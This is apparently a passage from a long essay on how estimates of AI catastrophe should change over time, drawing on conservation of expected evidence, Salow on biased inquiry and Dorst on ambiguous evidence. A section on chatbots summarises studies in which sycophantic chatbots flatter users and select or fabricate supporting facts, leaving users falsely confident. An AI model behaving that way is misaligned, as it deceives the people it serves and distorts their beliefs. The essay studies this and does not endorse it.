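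Safe years are even less informative if the danger is growing. Astral Codex Ten compares warnings about AI to those of a doctor whose patient keeps taking larger doses of an experimental drug. The patient survives 100, 250 and 500 milligrams and mocks the doctor for having worried each time, then dies after taking 1,000.

### Only survivors revise their estimates

If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be alive after it to hold a credence of 100%. The person who starts at 21.4% can therefore be sure that any estimate they make in 2037, based only on the passage of time, will be 13.1%. They seem able to expect a fall with no chance of a rise to balance it.

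Let p be today's estimate and d the chance that the catastrophe happens before the date of the revision. The survivors make up 1 − d of all futures, and p − d of all futures are ones in which they survive until that date but the catastrophe still comes before the deadline. The survivors' average estimate is therefore

(p − d)/(1 − d)

This is lower than p whenever d is above zero and p is below 100%. Here it is 11.8/90.4, or 13.1%.

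The survivors' lower average doesn't break the rule, because conservation of expected evidence applies to the average over all futures, and theirs leaves out the futures in which the catastrophe has happened. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, imagines a Martian called Jill, who studies eruptions on Earth from a planet where there is no risk of extinction. Jill would be alive in 2037 whatever happened on Earth. If she also started at 21.4% for our catastrophe, she would then be at 13.1% if Earth had survived and at 100% if it hadn't, and the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, would be 21.4%. People still living on Earth would also be at 13.1%, but if Earth hadn't survived, nobody there would be left to hold the 100% estimate.

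The survivors' average is also no reason to lower the estimate today. A patient facing an operation with a 5% risk of death knows that if they wake up, they'll be certain they survived, but it would be a mistake to conclude beforehand that the operation is safe. The planner would make the same mistake by lowering their estimate in June because every later self they can picture is calmer. Those later selves would know that some dangerous years had passed safely, which the planner doesn't know yet.

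The planner's question also covers permanent disempowerment, which some people might survive. Those people would then hold an estimate of 100%, so including them raises the survivors' average towards today's estimate.

A separate dispute is whether survivors can learn anything from having survived. *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people see the past through "alive-tinted glasses", because they would observe a safe past however unlikely it had been. Thomas quotes a similar argument that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made in 2005 about natural disasters that could sterilise a planet. He disagrees with it because he thinks people should go by the evidence they have, even though they couldn't have observed anything else.

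Thomas illustrates the point with ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher chose them because they were centenarians, their age is no evidence that the diet is healthy. But if the researcher chose ten young people on the diet at random and all of them lived to 100, their survival would be good evidence. Someone who writes down an estimate in 2027 and returns to it in 2037 seems much closer to the second case, since in 2027 they didn't know whether they would be alive to do so.

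Thomas expects some philosophers to reject his premise that people should match their credences to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will exist. But the fall from 21.4% to 13.1% doesn't depend on that premise, because the yearly risk in that example is already known. The dispute would affect only the smaller change, from 50% to 45%, in someone's credence that the yearly risk is 2%.

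### Deadlines that move

Unlike "by the end of 2050", which is a fixed deadline, "in the next 24 years" moves with the calendar. At a steady risk of 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe in the next 24 years is 21.4% at the start of 2027 and still 21.4% at the start of 2037, when the period runs to the end of 2060. Someone who estimates this chance every New Year's Day shouldn't expect it to fall just because time has passed.

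"By 2030" and "ever" are also different questions, and passing time affects their answers differently. Suppose someone puts the catastrophe at 5% by the end of 2030 and 30% ever. If 2030 ends safely, their answer to the first question falls to zero, but their answer to the second only falls to 25/95, or about 26%. (A forecaster whose expected date slips back by a year every year has a different problem, which only a record of several forecasts would reveal.)

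So a frightened person should ask whether the danger itself changes at their deadline. Someone who thinks that by 2050 humanity will either have learned to control advanced AI or have lost control of it has a good reason to feel better as 2050 approaches without a catastrophe. But if they expect a 1% risk every year for centuries, then in 2051 their estimate of a catastrophe by 2050 will be zero, while their estimate for the coming year will still be 1%, as it was in 2027.

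### Getting more worried first

Some people should expect their estimates to rise before they fall, even though they think they will probably be fine. Carlsmith gives an example that Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, suggested to him. You are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will tell you so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 80% of 10%, or 8%. After one mile, there is a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your estimate will fall to zero, and an 80% chance that you won't and it will rise to 10%. The average is still 8%. If you don't see the sign, your estimate will probably fall in the second mile, when you find that the waterfall is small.

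Another of Grace's examples is a long car trip due to start at 3 p.m., with a 10% chance of being cancelled. As 3 p.m. approaches and nobody cancels, the traveller's credence that they will have an accident that day should rise by about a ninth. It then falls gradually as the remaining distance shrinks.

The river example works only if the size of the waterfall stays hidden until late. If boaters could hear a big waterfall from a mile away, they would start to take reassurance from silence much earlier. Carlsmith thinks some AI risks may stay hidden like this, but that people should also expect clues and look hard for them.

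He gives a larger example, written in 2023, about a model that didn't exist yet. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", by your own standard. If it is, your estimate of AI doom will be 50%, and if it isn't, 10%. Your estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. It therefore has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall are both 6.4 points, so they cancel out.

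OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company said the model was its first to cross the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Such a model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Carlsmith made up his percentages for illustration and left each reader to decide what counts as scary smart, so the release doesn't confirm or refute them. But someone who held those numbers and finds Astra scary smart should now be at 50%. If they are at 80%, the extra 30 points can't be explained by Astra being as clever as they expected.

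Carlsmith also uses GPT-6 to give a numerical example of the foreseeable fear that his essay is about. Beforehand, a person might guess that their estimate would be only 20% if GPT-6 turned out to be scary smart, which makes their overall estimate 18%. Then they try the model, feel afraid, and their estimate rises to 50%. He thinks his own estimate of 5% by 2070 was too low for the same reason. He had given a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would arrive by then, so his 5% implied that when he faced such systems, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would be fine. On reflection, he expected to be much more scared than that.

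### What a frightened person can look forward to

Someone who thinks the arguments for AI catastrophe are confused should expect evidence to reveal the confusion, perhaps through a long stall in AI progress or better methods for seeing what goes on inside a model. They should therefore expect to grow less worried over the years. If they keep growing more worried instead, they should take that as a sign that their low estimate was wrong. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% should expect most of the news to be bad, and their main hope is the small chance of a discovery that greatly lowers their estimate.

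Someone who believes in a steady yearly risk can expect their estimate to fall slowly as the years pass, usually by less than a percentage point a year if they are at 20%. If they think the catastrophe would come suddenly, without warning signs, a quiet decade should reassure them only because those years of risk have passed. The absence of warning signs is little evidence of safety, since they wouldn't have expected any.

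The river example fits people who think that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match humans at most kinds of thinking) will probably arrive and that humanity will probably survive it. Suppose the planner got their 20% by giving such AI an 80% chance of arriving in time to matter, and a 25% chance of causing catastrophe if it does. If progress stalls for good, their estimate falls to zero. But they think there is an 80% chance that progress will continue, in which case their estimate will rise to 25% before it can fall to 10%. The summer's news is then more likely to raise their estimate slightly than to lower it.

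This planner can at least take some comfort in knowing that the arrival of the AI they expected should raise their estimate by 5 points in all. When another impressive model comes out in midsummer, their 20% estimate already includes most of what frightens them about it, so they shouldn't add it again.

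## Whether reading only reassuring sources can lower an estimate honestly

Suppose the planner decides to spend the summer reading only people who think the danger is exaggerated. The planner intends to read carefully and believe only what the arguments support, but expects reassuring arguments to support a lower estimate.

In 2011 the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that people might give themselves a useful belief by finding good reasons to hold it. They might also come across good reasons against it, but could reduce that risk by choosing what to read. Someone trying to believe in God, for example, might "read books written by believers, and avoid books by atheists". This seems more respectable than hypnosis, because the reader still responds rationally to every argument they meet.

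In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* (*Mind*, 2018), Salow quotes Parfit's suggestion and argues that it can't work for someone who knows what they are doing.

### What makes an inquiry biased

Salow's main example is a person who wants to believe that their colleagues like them, whether or not it's true. They could talk mostly to the friendliest colleagues and avoid the harshest comments online. Salow counts an inquiry as biased towards a claim if the expected change in how strongly the person's evidence supports that claim is positive.

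The planner now assigns an 80% probability to there being no catastrophe and would like to raise it. Suppose an inquiry had a 90% chance of raising that probability by 10 points and a 10% chance of lowering it by 5. The expected change would be 9 minus 0.5, or 8.5 points, so the inquiry would be biased. Waiting for the panel's verdict is unbiased because the possible gains and losses, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out.

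The definition concerns the evidence a person receives, not what they end up believing. Salow imagines printing the case for a claim in a bold font on good paper and the case against it in Comic Sans. This might well change a reader's mind, but it doesn't bias the evidence, because the arguments are the same in any font. He also sets aside plans that rely on forgetting, and cases where the person's own action is evidence, as when someone who wonders whether they will get lung cancer takes up smoking. This leaves "open-eyed" attempts to tilt the evidence, in which the person knows how they are choosing it and will remember.

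### Why the plan undermines itself

Salow compares the selective reader to a juror who has heard only the prosecution. A stranger who heard the prosecutor's facts might reasonably conclude that the defendant was guilty. But the juror knew that the prosecutor would present only incriminating facts. If the case is about as strong as the juror would expect even against an innocent person, the juror should keep an open mind. The juror may still become convinced of the defendant's guilt if the defence is weaker than expected.

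The same goes for someone who chooses a creationist book over a biology textbook, hoping to doubt evolution. They expect the book to describe facts that are hard for evolution to explain. If they are confident that it does, they must be confident that such facts exist, and their present view of evolution should already allow for them. If the facts turn out to be easier to explain than they expected, the book should leave them more confident of evolution.

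Suppose the planner is about to read an essay by a well-known optimist about AI. They expect it to cover perhaps some past panics about technology and some evidence that current models usually do what people ask, and their 20% estimate already takes this into account. They see a 50% chance that the essay will be about as strong as they expect, which would leave their estimate at 20%. They see a 30% chance that it will be stronger, which would lower their estimate to 12%, and a 20% chance that it will be weaker, which would raise it to 32%. The weighted average is 10 plus 3.6 plus 6.4, or 20%.

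An optimistic essay can raise the planner's estimate of catastrophe. If an able optimist has spent months on the best case for calm and the result is weak, the planner has learned that the reassuring arguments are worse than they had assumed. If the planner feels sure that the essay will be stronger than they expect, their expectations are too low.

How much a one-sided essay should change its reader's estimate also depends on how much material the author had to choose from. Suppose every research finding about AI is either reassuring or alarming. Each finding has a 60% chance of being reassuring if no catastrophe is coming, and a 40% chance if one is. The optimist wants to fill an essay with five reassuring findings and will leave out any alarming ones. The planner knows all this and how many findings the optimist looked through.

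| Findings the optimist looked through | Chance of finding five reassuring ones | Planner's estimate if the essay has all five | Planner's estimate if the optimist finds fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| 10 | 74% | 9.9% | 48.8% |
| 20 | 99% | 19.2% | 97.6% |

The essay could present the same five findings in every row. If the optimist looked at only those five, they are strong evidence against a catastrophe. If the optimist picked them out of twenty, they are almost no evidence, because the optimist could nearly always have found five reassuring ones even with a catastrophe on the way. A planner who ignores this selection will lower the estimate to 3.2% in every row, while the estimates of a planner who allows for it will average 20% in each row.

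Yudkowsky uses "clever arguer" for someone who settles on a conclusion first and then looks for arguments to support it. A listener should estimate beforehand how convincing such a one-sided case would probably sound, and then change their mind only to the extent that the actual case is better or worse than that.

Ignoring clever arguers altogether would be a mistake. A valid mathematical proof that some method keeps AI under control would be just as valid if a company had paid its author to find it. Judging an argument on its merits is hard, though, because how persuasive it sounds may depend more on the writer's talent than on the facts, and a planner may mistake good writing for a good argument.

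### What the proof assumes

Salow adds a formal argument to these examples. It resembles the proof of conservation of expected evidence but makes explicit an assumption he calls the *access principle*. Under this principle, a person's evidence always settles what is and isn't part of their evidence. He also assumes that the person forgets nothing, knows what each piece of evidence would support, and won't discover possibilities they had never thought of. Under these assumptions, the expected change in support is zero, so nobody can deliberately bias their own inquiry.

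Some philosophers reject the access principle. They think that someone who sees a red wall in good light has conclusive evidence that it is red. Someone looking at a white wall under a red lamp learns only that it looks red, and can't tell that they have learned less. Salow replies that, if this were right, a person who wanted to believe they were popular could ask a well-informed friend to paint a white wall red if they were popular, and to shine a red light on it if they weren't. Looking at the wall would then give them either conclusive evidence that they were popular or no evidence either way. Salow thinks this plan obviously wouldn't work, and takes that as a reason to keep the principle.

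In his doctoral thesis, *Access and anticipation* (2015), Salow suggests a compromise in which people may sometimes be unable to tell what they should believe, but can't rationally expect to be in that position. The philosopher Kevin Dorst disagrees with Salow's conclusion. He thinks evidence can be ambiguous in a way that makes some predictable changes of mind rational.

The planner's reading list is much simpler than the wall. They know who wrote the essays and why they chose them, so a doubt about the access principle isn't by itself a reason for them to expect the essays to lower their estimate. The same applies when they ask a friend to pass on the panel's verdict only if it is good, because silence would then be bad news.

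### Stopping at 10%

The planner could choose when to stop reading, as they did with the three books, rather than what to read. Suppose they stop reading only the optimists and read findings picked at random, with the same 60% and 40% chances as before. One reassuring finding lowers their estimate from 20% to 14.3%, and a second lowers it to exactly 10%. Each alarming finding cancels out a reassuring one, so they will reach 10% as soon as they have read two more reassuring findings than alarming ones.

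If they read exactly ten findings, they have a 54% chance of finishing at 10% or below. If they read up to ten but stop as soon as they reach 10%, the chance rises to 67%. Their expected final estimate is 20% either way. Stopping early rules out ending below 10%. It also raises their average final estimate when they miss the target, from 36% to 41%.

With unlimited time, they would have an 89% chance of reaching 10%, the highest chance possible according to Davis's proof. In the other 11% of cases, they would keep reading forever and become more and more certain of catastrophe.

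Salow discusses a stopping rule that looks even more biased. Someone knows that a coin is either fair or weighted towards heads, and tosses it until it has landed heads more often than tails. This is bound to happen eventually, but it isn't always evidence that the coin is weighted, because a small lead for heads after many tosses is what a fair coin would tend to produce. Suppose the weighted coin lands heads 60% of the time and the two possibilities start out equally likely. If the first toss is heads, the probability that the coin is weighted rises to 55%. If heads takes the lead only on the 99th toss, with 50 heads and 49 tails, the probability falls to 14%. Overall, there is an 82% chance that the tosses will favour the weighted coin, though usually only slightly.

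A stopping rule can therefore help someone who cares only about reaching a particular number. Salow borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, in which a person wants at least 0.9 support for the claim that they are popular and doesn't care what level they end up with otherwise. That person can keep inquiring until they reach 0.9 and then stop, and their inquiry will still be unbiased. The planner likewise wants to be 90% confident that there will be no catastrophe. If they reach that level and have counted every alarming finding along the way, their 10% estimate of catastrophe is honest.

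### Asking a chatbot for reassurance

The planner might also ask a chatbot at two in the morning whether everything is going to be all right. Chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Suppose the planner thinks the chatbot would reassure them 95% of the time, whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Their estimate after a reassuring answer should be

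(0.2 × 0.95)/(0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 20%

The reassurance is not evidence. If the chatbot were slightly less likely to reassure the planner when a catastrophe was coming, say 90% of the time instead of 95%, a reassuring answer should lower their estimate to 19.1% and any other answer should raise it to 33%. The chatbot may also mention facts that the planner didn't know, and they should treat those like the facts in the optimist's essay.

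People who don't make this allowance could go badly wrong even if their reasoning is otherwise perfect. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) modelled a user who tells a chatbot which hypothesis they favour. The chatbot replies with examples that would be typical if that hypothesis were true, and the user, unaware of this, treats them as a fair sample of the world. Batista and Griffiths proved that the user's credences stay the same on average if the user voices each hypothesis with a probability equal to their credence in it, because the examples then arrive as often as the user expects. But an individual user who keeps getting examples that fit the same hypothesis becomes increasingly confident of it without getting any closer to the truth.

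The planner's average estimate would fall, because someone who wants comfort will always state the hopeful hypothesis. If findings are reassuring 60% of the time under that hypothesis, a single reply would lower an unsuspecting planner's estimate from 20% to 19.5% on average. Several hundred replies would bring it close to zero, whatever the real danger.

Batista and Griffiths also ran an experiment in which 557 people tried to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". A chatbot gave them further sequences over three rounds. Of those who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those whose chatbot had no special instructions about which sequences to choose. Confidence fell by 56.8 points on a 100-point scale in the random-sequence group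 and rose by 5.4 in the other. The task was an abstract game with little at stake, and 16% of the random-sequence group never gave a final confidence rating, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to beliefs about AI.

It may help to know that a chatbot is sycophantic. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated 100-round conversations with users who always condition correctly on what they think they have learned. Each user starts at 50% on a question with two possible answers. In each round, the user voices an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of data and reports on one. Sometimes it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. Otherwise, it gives whichever report best supports the user's opinion, even if it has to make one up. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for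 each rate of sycophancy and counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

When the chatbot was always sycophantic, this happened to half of the users who didn't suspect sycophancy. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made this less common, but it still happened more often than with an impartial chatbot, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. A chatbot can mislead someone with true statements alone if it leaves out the ones they don't want to hear.

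Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and worked out how sycophantic it was as they went along, did much better. But when 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic, it still misled them more often than an impartial chatbot did. Above that range, they quickly noticed the sycophancy and stopped trusting the chatbot. They found sycophancy harder to detect when the chatbot only selected which true facts to present than when it also made things up.

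This doesn't contradict Salow's argument, because the simulations fix the right answer and the chatbot's rate of sycophancy, while the user is uncertain about both. An informed user's expected credence, averaged over everything they think possible, still equals their present one. By reasoning like Davis's, if a user starts at 50% and models the chatbot correctly, their chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the wrong answer is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the rates of sycophancy they consider possible.

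Chandra and colleagues compare their result to a prosecutor who can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. Suppose the judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 30% and convicts at 50% or above. If the prosecutor orders an investigation that will settle whether the defendant is guilty, the judge will convict 30% of the time. But a vaguer investigation might leave the judge at 50% in six cases out of ten and at 0% in the other four. The average is still 30%, but the judge now convicts twice as often. A chatbot could use the same method to raise the chance that the planner ends up at 10%, up to Davis's ceiling.

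Experiments with people have had more mixed results. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered studies with a total of 1,604 participants. Some read a chatbot's reply to an imagined dispute, and others discussed a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. People who got sycophantic replies were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship than people who got non-sycophantic ones.

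That comparison doesn't show how people would have fared without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions after talking to a chatbot and others without one. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings, narrowing the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the opposite.

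Their explanation is that the chatbot also gave people useful information, including points against the view they already held. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the narrowing largely disappeared, but people's choices were still no further apart than without a chat. So a planner who asks an ordinary chatbot for comfort may also get counterarguments, and could even end up more worried. However, none of the 30 tasks involved a frightening belief that the person badly wanted to lose, and each conversation lasted at most four minutes.

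### Knowing about the selection and falling for it anyway

Salow's argument is about the evidence people receive, and he accepts that they often fail to allow for how it was selected. Reading only optimists might therefore be very effective at changing the planner's belief. It would work because the planner had treated one-sided evidence as balanced, despite having picked the side themselves.

Warnings don't reliably prevent this. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some participants saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot a little less than people who saw no banner, but they were about as convinced that they were in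 the right and about as unwilling to make amends. The banner may still have had a small effect on these outcomes that the study couldn't detect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them, or that the warning didn't reduce the feeling of being understood.

A more specific warning seems to help. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) asked 1,500 British adults to talk to a chatbot that argued for one side of a policy issue. It moved their attitudes by an average of 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A label identifying it as AI made no real difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew. But when participants first saw the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would take and that it should hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

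If those participants had allowed fully for the one-sidedness, and had judged correctly how good the chatbot's arguments would be, their average shift should have been about zero. They may have failed to discount what they heard, or they may have underestimated how well a chatbot can argue. (Support for a policy also isn't a credence, so the comparison is only rough.)

The planner knows even more about their reading list than these participants knew about the chatbot, since they compiled it. That knowledge will help only if they use it, for example by writing down, before they open each essay, which arguments they expect to find and how strong they expect them to be. If the essay matches those expectations, their estimate should still be 20% when they finish it, even if they feel much calmer.

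## Ambiguous evidence and the claim that predictable revision can be rational

People often know before reading a book which way it will shift their opinion. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) recalls that before reading Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* and Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the 21st Century*, he could tell that Pinker would make him more optimistic about the economic system and Piketty less. He also asks readers to guess how many extreme weather events the United States will have in the next 50 years, and how their guess would change if they read only the most dire climate reports. It would clearly rise. Someone with an unexplained lump can likewise expect an hour of searching online to leave them more worried.

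Moving to a new place can have the same effect. In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. He had no opinion on whether there is a real distinction between statements that are true because of what they mean and statements that are true because of how the world is. Most students at Oxford thought there was and most at Harvard thought there wasn't, so Cohen could foresee which opinion he would probably form at each, even though choosing Oxford gave him no evidence on the question.

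If conservation of expected evidence applies to every rational change of mind, all these people are foreseeing their own mistakes. Dorst thinks some of them may be reasoning well, because their evidence is *ambiguous*, meaning that the rational response to it is unclear.

### A search for a missing word

In Dorst's main example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and gaps, such as P?A?ET ("planet"), can be completed to make an English word. She knows that the string was chosen by tossing a fair coin, and that there is a word to find if the coin landed heads and none if it landed tails. Her credence that there is a word should therefore start at 50%.

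Suppose Haley finds half of the words that exist. Out of 600 puzzles, 300 have no word. She finds the word in 150 of the others and misses it in the remaining 150. If she finds a word, her credence that there is one should rise to 100%. If she doesn't, a standard Bayesian would tell her to condition on that failure. She fails in 450 puzzles, 150 of which have a word, so her credence should fall to 33%. Her average credence over all 600 puzzles is then 50%, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

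Dorst thinks this misses something about failed searches. Haley stares at ?E?RT, tries a few letters, and runs out of time with a nagging feeling that she has overlooked something obvious. If somebody then says "heart", she may feel that she should have seen it. She knew the word all along, so in a sense 33% was too low given what she knew. But she might have had the same nagging feeling about a string with no completion, for which 33% would have been right.

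In Dorst's model, strings that have a completion look "word-like", and Haley should respond to this even when she can't find the word. If she misses a word, her rational credence that the string has a completion is 67%. But she can't tell for certain whether a string is word-like, so after a failed search she doesn't know whether her credence should be 33% or 67%.

| What happens | Chance | Credence in a word, standard Bayesian | Rational credence, Dorst's model |
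|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| There is a word, but Haley misses it | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| Haley finds the word | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

Before the search, Haley can expect it to raise her rational credence by 8 points on average and to make her more accurate. If she stayed at 50%, her average squared error would be 0.25. The standard response to the search would reduce it to 0.17, and the response in Dorst's model to 0.08. The average credence rises in his model because the rational credence always moves towards the truth but moves further when there is a word.

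### The theorem and the assumption it drops

Dorst counts a change of credence as rational if the person would have been happy beforehand to let their later self decide for them. He shows that this is equivalent to expecting the later credences to be at least as accurate as the earlier ones on every question. It also means that no bookmaker could Dutch-book the person, as long as the bets on offer were fixed in advance.

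Dorst's theorem has two parts. If rational people are always certain which credences are rational for them, a change meets his standard only if it satisfies the Reflection principle, so nobody can rationally expect to shift in a particular direction. If they are sometimes uncertain, every ambiguous change that meets the standard violates the principle. On his definition of rationality, ambiguity is therefore necessary and sufficient for rational shifts that a person can expect in advance.

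He drops the assumption of that certainty, which he calls No Ambiguity. The proof about the panel's verdict also relied on it. The planner had to condition on success, failure or silence, and could always tell which had happened. Haley can tell whether she found a word, but not whether the string was word-like.

### From a small drift to a confident prediction

Haley's rational credence rises by 8 points on average, but it falls in the half of the puzzles that have no word, so it is no more likely to rise than to fall in a single search. Dorst therefore needs many searches in a row to explain cases like Cohen's, where someone can be fairly confident of a large shift.

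Suppose Haley does 101 puzzles, each with its own coin. At the start, she is 50% confident that more than half of the coins landed heads. If every search has the effect shown in the table, her average credence in heads will rise to about 58%. Because the coins are independent, she should then be about 98% confident that more than half landed heads. She could have predicted this from the start, although she had no reason to think the coins favoured heads.

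A series like this can't meet Dorst's original standard. If Haley is almost certain that she will end up 98% confident of something she now considers 50% likely, she must expect to be wrong nearly half the time. So Dorst relaxes the standard and lets her forget things that don't matter to her. After each puzzle, she forgets the letters but keeps her credence about the coin. She can no longer ask herself whether the string was word-like, so she has no reason to revise that credence, and the next search again looks worthwhile. He proves that Haley can expect every step in such a series to leave her at least as accurate about the coins, even though the whole series will predictably make her confident of something she initially doubted.

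Dorst calls this a tragedy and admits that some readers will prefer to keep the original standard and reject the series. He also conjectures that the series would be blocked if Haley cared about which opinions were rational as well as about the coins.

### The experiment

Dorst tested whether people drift in this way. He recruited 250 English speakers online and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each participant received evidence about four coin tosses, either from word puzzles or from marbles drawn from urns. In the word-puzzle group, half knew that heads meant there was a word to find, and half knew that tails did. In the urn group, half knew that heads meant the urn held one black marble and one of another colour, and that tails meant it held no black marbles. For the rest, heads and tails were swapped. A black marble settles the question, just as finding a word does. Any other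 marble is weak evidence, but it isn't ambiguous, because a simple calculation shows that the right credence that the urn holds a black marble is 33%.

| Evidence | Average confidence in heads, if heads allowed a decisive result | Average confidence in heads, if tails allowed a decisive result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 points |
| Marbles | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 points |

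The gap was clearly larger for the word puzzles than for the marbles, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.2 to 22.6 points for the difference. But among people for whom heads allowed a decisive result, the predicted difference between the two wasn't statistically significant.

A check of the mechanism also gave a mixed result. If people respond to word-likeness, those who miss a word should be more confident that there was one than those who had no word to find. They were more confident, by 42% to 39%, but the difference could easily have been chance. It became larger and statistically significant when Dorst counted people as having found a word only if they reported 100% confidence. He hadn't planned that analysis, but he had some reason for it, because 39% of those who said they had found a word were less than 95% confident that there was one.

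The experiment shows that people drift in a direction the experimenter can predict, but it can't show that the drift is rational. When there was no word, participants' average confidence that there was one stayed close to 50%. If they were finding about half of the words, their confidence should have fallen to 33% under both Dorst's model and the standard one. Perhaps they gave too little weight to a failed search, and did so more with words than with marbles because the words were harder.

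### Finding flaws in arguments about AI

Looking for a flaw in an argument is like looking for a missing word. If you find the flaw, you usually know what to think, but if you don't, the argument may be sound or you may have missed something. Dorst uses this to explain why people who examine the same evidence often come to disagree more. The philosopher Thomas Kelly had argued that it can be reasonable to look harder for flaws in studies that surprise you, but that the resulting change in your opinion is rational only if you don't realise you are being selective. Dorst thinks it can be rational even if you do.

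Suppose the planner, whose estimate is still 20%, reads an alarming essay about AI. They think its argument is equally likely to be sound, which would put their estimate at 25%, or flawed, which would put it at 15%. They expect to find half of the flaws that exist. A standard Bayesian would lower the estimate to 15% after finding a flaw and raise it to 21.7% after finding none, for an average of 20%. In Dorst's model, the rational estimate is 15% if the planner finds a flaw, 18.3% if they miss one and 21.7% if there is none to find. The average is 19.2%, so the planner can expect careful checking to lower their estimate by 0.8 points.

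Checking a soothing essay would have the opposite effect, raising the planner's estimate to 20.8% on average. Someone who checked both kinds equally well would expect the two effects to cancel out. But people tend to be better at finding flaws in arguments against what they already believe. Someone who has spent years answering alarming arguments may reasonably expect to learn more from checking another one than from checking a soothing essay, because they seldom find flaws in soothing essays. If they choose the alarming essay every time, each choice looks sensible, but their estimate gradually falls. In the same way, the estimate of a worried person who is practised at finding flaws in soothing essays would gradually rise if they kept checking those.

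Dorst simulated two groups of 100 people that both started at 50% on some claim. One group was better at finding flaws in studies that supported the claim, and the other in studies that opposed it. Each person always checked the study they expected to improve their accuracy most. The groups' averages ended at about 39% and 60%, respectively. The size of the gap depends on settings that Dorst chose, such as how unequal people's skills are and how quickly their opinions harden.

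People's estimates might drift even if they check nothing, provided they recognise good arguments more easily than bad ones. A hurried reader may not notice that "Jack has a gun every weekend" doesn't imply that he had none on Monday. Suppose the planner skims an optimist's essay that would justify 15% if its argument were good and 25% if it were bad, and considers the two equally likely. If the argument is good, they become 90% sure that it is, and their estimate falls from 20% to 16%. If it is bad, they become only 60% sure that it is, and their estimate rises to 21%. The average is 18.5%. Dorst describes this part of his account as speculative.

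### Replies from the other side

Salow and Dorst draw opposite conclusions from much the same mathematics. Salow keeps the access principle because, without it, people could bias their own inquiries. Dorst's simplest model illustrates the kind of bias that worries Salow. In the model, a good case and a bad case are equally likely. In the good case, the person becomes certain that they are in it. In the bad case, they learn nothing, not even that they have learned nothing, and stay at 50%. Averaged over the two cases, their credence that they are in the good case rises from 50% to 75%.

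Salow's example of the friend who either paints a wall red or shines a red light on it has the same structure. On this model, someone who is 50% sure of being popular could expect to reach 75% just by looking at the wall, which is very hard to believe. Dorst doesn't have to accept every supposed case of this kind, but he needs to explain why a failed word search is ambiguous if the wall isn't.

One difference is that Haley is trying to work out what follows from words she already knows, rather than gathering evidence from outside. Salow says his formal argument doesn't straightforwardly cover such "armchair" inquiry, and he leaves open whether people can bias it, though he thinks doing so is at least much harder than it seems. Checking an essay for flaws is also largely armchair inquiry, so any exception to the principle the planner can find is more likely to lie in how they think about an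 argument than in which essays they choose to read.

Defenders of the standard view reply that Haley's evidence isn't ambiguous once somebody describes it fully. If a string gives her a hunch that there is a word, she can condition on the hunch. Suppose that, when she finds no word, she gets a hunch in 100 of the 150 puzzles that have one and in 100 of the 300 that don't. Her credence should then be 50% with a hunch and 20% without. Her average credence across all 600 puzzles, including the 150 where she finds the word, is again 50%. Any uncertainty about what the hunch means belongs in her starting credences. On this view, people may well drift as Dorst describes, but the drift is a sign of error and happens because nobody can keep track of so many probabilities.

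Dorst would answer that this assumes Haley can always tell whether she has had the hunch. He thinks people can respond to things they can't identify with certainty, just as someone can be humble without knowing it.

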